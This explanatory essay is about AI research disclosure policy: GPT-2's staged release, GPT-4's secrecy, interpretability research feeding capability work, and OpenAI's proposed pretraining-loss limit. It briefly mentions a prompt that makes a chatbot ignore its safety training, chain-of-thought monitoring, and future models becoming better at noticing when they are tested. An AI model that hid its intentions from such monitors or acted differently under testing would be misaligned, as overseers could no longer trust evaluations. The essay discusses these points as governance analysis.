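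The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves, and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. The benefit to defenders depends on how many more people would work on a defence once they knew about the problem, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

In computer security, publication often favours defenders. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the maker privately, waits a few months for a patch, and then publishes. Most browsers install the patch automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe note that AI researchers have borrowed ideas about disclosure from this field, and warn that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders may be different for AI. For example, people can use a model to write convincing lies, and a software patch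 can't make readers harder to deceive.

Whether to publish a result can also depend on how the model is released. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. If the chatbot runs only on the company's servers, the company can block the prompt within days, and publishing it after that does little harm. If anyone can download the weights, existing copies will stay vulnerable, so publishing the exact prompt mainly helps attackers.

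This test works badly for general efficiency gains. A method that cuts training compute by a tenth is neither a weapon nor a flaw that defenders can patch. It makes a model that finds security flaws slightly cheaper to train, both for criminals and for the companies that want to fix those flaws. If it helps both sides equally, the test gives no reason to withhold it. But when effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, publishing such a method can make dangerous models arrive up to 16 days sooner.

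Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only intentional misuse, leaving out structural risks, in which people's circumstances lead to harm that nobody intends. For example, a company might cut its safety tests short because its rivals have caught up. This kind of harm is central to the argument for keeping efficiency gains secret. Their questions about whether others would find a result anyway and be able to use it are still worth asking about a training method.

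### GPT-2

OpenAI withheld part of its research when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper describing the model's design and results, along with the smallest of four versions, but not the weights of the three larger versions, the training code or the text of the eight million web pages used for training. The company feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam. It then released the larger versions in stages, while its staff and outside partners looked for misuse and studied ways to detect machine-written text.

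| Date in 2019 | What came out | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | OpenAI's smallest version | 124 million |
| May | OpenAI's second version | 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI's third version | 774 million |
| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of the largest version | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI's largest version | 1.5 billion |

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to make their copy. OpenAI had explained in its paper how it chose the web pages, so they could assemble a similar collection. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, had announced his own attempt in June. After talking to OpenAI, he decided not to release his model, which proved much weaker than the original. Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs about ten weeks later, so his decision delayed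 the release of a copy only briefly.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated that version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave text from the August version. OpenAI's leadership now thinks the original worry about misuse was misplaced.

The worry about GPT-2 was probably wrong, but waiting to release it was still reasonable. OpenAI couldn't have recalled the weights if it had found serious misuse, and a delay of under nine months set other researchers back fairly little. Secrecy alone could have protected the largest version for only about six months, because the paper contained most of what others needed to copy it.

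The staged release was also unlikely to slow the development of better models. A developer building a more powerful model needed the paper's main finding, that a larger network trained on more varied text learns tasks nobody trained it for. OpenAI published that on the first day. Withholding the weights was a sensible precaution against spammers, who wanted a finished model, but it kept very little from competing laboratories.

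### The GPT-4 report

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. Its technical report gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but didn't specify which reason applied to which detail.

A company would hide its training method whether it wanted to protect its profits or feared that someone might use the method to build a dangerous model. Hiding the sources of its training data could serve a third purpose, since it makes copyright claims harder to bring.

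Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason for secrecy than safety at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. But this is one executive's account, and many people probably influenced the decision for different reasons.

Time can help to separate commercial motives for secrecy from safety motives. Anyone can now download models much better than GPT-4, so its size and training compute have little commercial value left and would hardly help anyone build something dangerous. OpenAI still hasn't disclosed them. Neither of the reasons in the GPT-4 report explains this well, although a company may see nothing to gain from publishing details of an old product.

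The report did include one useful measurement, showing that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Competitors could learn from this that scaling laws still held at GPT-4's size, but not how to build the model.

### Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Their results could show whether a model is deceiving its users, but someone who understands why a network works may also see how to build a better one.

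This has already happened on a small scale. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Janelle Ortiz", for example, an induction head helps the model predict "Ortiz" the next time "Janelle" appears. Later that year, a group that included FlashAttention's inventor, Tri Dao, was working on state-space models, a kind of network that handles long texts with less computation than attention does. The group used induction as a test, found that existing state-space models did poorly at it, and designed a new layer called H3 to fix this. A small network that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted web text slightly better than a comparable Transformer.

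Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think researchers should do all of it in the open forever. He argues that if the field ever understands AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, it will probably find serious capability improvements first, and that researchers should be working in private by then. He would like a network of people at different organisations who share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems.

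He doesn't want the field to keep its research secret yet. In 2023 he guessed that it was nowhere near findings that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would stop the field from growing. He also thinks it is much more important to keep direct capability research private. His position is narrower than Tamsin Leake's call for researchers to stop publishing almost all their ideas about AI.

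In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, also from 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan conclude that researchers should decide case by case, comparing how much a result helps safety with how easily someone could use it to advance capabilities. Researchers would first show the riskier results to a small number of trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. Under this policy, they would normally publish a tool that detects when a model is lying immediately, because other groups could check and improve it. They would show an explanation of why one network design learns faster than another to the trusted readers first.

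H3 shows how hard that judgement can be. The paper on induction heads explained how models learn from examples in a prompt, and was meant to help make AI safer. A careful reader in early 2022 might well have cleared it for publication without guessing that designers of rival networks would use it as a test. But the harm was small, because nearly all leading language models still rely on attention. The record so far favours publishing most interpretability work, with the kind of private check that Hobbhahn and Chan suggest for results that explain what makes a network efficient.

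Soares's plan also becomes harder to carry out if the field grows in the open, because many more people will be able to make the dangerous discovery and the network will have to persuade nearly all of them to keep it secret. It would therefore help to agree on the rules before anyone has a discovery to withhold.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 base models, measured on a sample of its own code. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. A loss, or log-perplexity, of L means that the model assigned the correct next token a probability of e^−L, on a geometric average.

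| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model that solved open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to support a proposal. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measures, and not to pass it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Developers now use chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful, and one possible condition for passing the limit is a successor to this method. He expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to have major new abilities that perhaps nobody is testing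 for, and to be better at noticing when they are being tested. PYMNTS points out that he did not set the first limit or a date for it.

Log-perplexity may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures. These show a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range takes five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

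The factor of seven exaggerates how unusual 2026 was, because Cotra and colleagues compare the recent progress with an average that includes a long flat stretch. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only months apart, but GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gives a similar but more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research producing results at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining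 problems, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and quickly train larger models on the chips it had bought in the meantime.

If gw is right, the 2026 gains are a backlog that OpenAI can use up only once, and log-perplexity should soon start to fall more slowly. If AI's contributions to model design are growing quickly, it may keep falling at the same rate or faster. Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that many fundamental pretraining advances will come in quick succession as soon as 2027, because the 0.76 model's ability in mathematics appeared so suddenly. We can't tell from the published figures which view is right, because they don't include training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP.

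### Problems with a limit based on loss

Log-perplexity depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose one model reads a 1,000-byte file of code as 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 nats, for a total of 200 nats. Another model predicts the file equally well but splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its average loss is 1.00 nats and it looks much worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.20 nats or 0.29 bits per byte.

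Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says developers may need to report bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because both models use the same tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the private code sample. Other companies don't have that access. If OpenAI didn't correct for its change of tokeniser after GPT-4, longer tokens could explain part of the flat stretch, although Zvi doubts that the overall shape of the curve is a measurement error.

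The choice of text used to measure loss also matters. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. If companies agreed on a limit based on loss, a company could evade it by leaving most code out of pretraining, which would raise the model's loss on the code sample, and teaching the model to program later. To prevent this, the companies would need to measure loss on many kinds of text, preferably chosen by someone else.

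A company could also stop at the agreed log-perplexity and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. Google DeepMind researchers quoted by PYMNTS say a low log-perplexity doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate. The lowest possible loss on real code is also unknown, so nobody can say how much ability cutting the last few hundredths would add.

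Even so, a limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute. Under a compute limit, a method that makes training three times as efficient lets every developer build a model that would previously have needed three times the permitted compute. Under a loss limit, the same method only reduces the compute needed to train the permitted model. Publishing it would then help more developers reach the limit without taking the leaders past it, provided they all kept to the agreement. A METR employee quoted by Zvi, writing in a personal capacity, prefers a loss limit for much the same reason, since a large part of the current acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

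Companies that agreed to a shared cap might not keep to it. Hindustan Times notes that it is also unclear whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models will accept one. OpenAI couldn't enforce a limit on companies that don't publish their loss, let alone on those that haven't agreed to one.

### Publishing a measurement or a method

OpenAI's figures show how much its models improved, but not how it improved them. If Kaplan and colleagues' power law applied to this code, and no part of the loss were unavoidable, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much effective compute. A competitor could calculate this but still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had used 37 times as many operations or found better methods. The competitor would have to run its own experiments to find out which methods worked.

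The measurement still helps competitors somewhat, as Pachocki admits. Raschka welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving while reasoning models were getting most of the attention. A research manager choosing between a larger pretraining run and more reinforcement learning could use that information. OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped competitors in a similar way.

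Adding training compute to the chart would also show competitors whether OpenAI had become more efficient or merely spent more, and roughly how much a rival model should cost. Outsiders need the same figures to tell whether progress depends on chips or on methods. But the figures would help a competitor much less than the training recipe, which would save it months of failed experiments.

Anthropic's position shows that a company may withhold even a measurement. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, strongly suspects that the redacted parts of METR's report contain equivalent loss figures for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. OpenAI acknowledged a downside to disclosing its figures but judged it worth accepting, so Calvin is a little too quick to argue that the disclosure shows such figures can't be very commercially sensitive. Zvi accepts that the downside was real but still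 calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because it recently sold shares to the public and the rules limit what it can say until 14 December. Investors could also ask why such an important figure wasn't in its prospectus.

### What the companies publish now

Google DeepMind used to publish its most important methods soon after finding them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers said they had to convince several colleagues before they could publish, and one said they could not imagine the company releasing something like the Transformer paper now. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

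A six-month delay is a compromise that gives Google time to use a method before its rivals can. By one estimate, others found a working version of o1's method within about four months, so a six-month delay would protect most of that lead. But it wouldn't delay the first dangerous model if Google built that model. The policy makes more sense as protection for Google's products than as a way to give safety researchers time.

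In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress, but that it would share much of its safety research. It has published many interpretability results, including the work on induction heads. In 2026 it defended its redactions to METR's report in similar terms. The policy has been fairly consistent, but it now covers evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research as well as the methods behind it. Anthropic does publish the overall trend in its models' capabilities, the kind of measurement OpenAI released.

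DeepSeek publishes far more about its methods. Its report on DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, described the network's design, how the company trained it with 8-bit numbers and how it kept 2,048 chips busy. The report also gave the length of the final training run, about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. The paper on R1 described two approaches that had failed, which competitors usually have to learn from their own experiments. In January 2026 DeepSeek expanded that paper from 22 pages to 86. Around the same time it published a new way of connecting the layers of a network, which it had tested on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The method added 6.7 per cent to training time.

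DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping methods secret gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that the lasting value lies in its staff and what they learn. Publishing also attracts researchers who want credit for their work, which matters to a company that can't offer them as many chips as its American rivals can.

Even DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data, so a competitor that copies its network design still has to collect and filter trillions of tokens of text.
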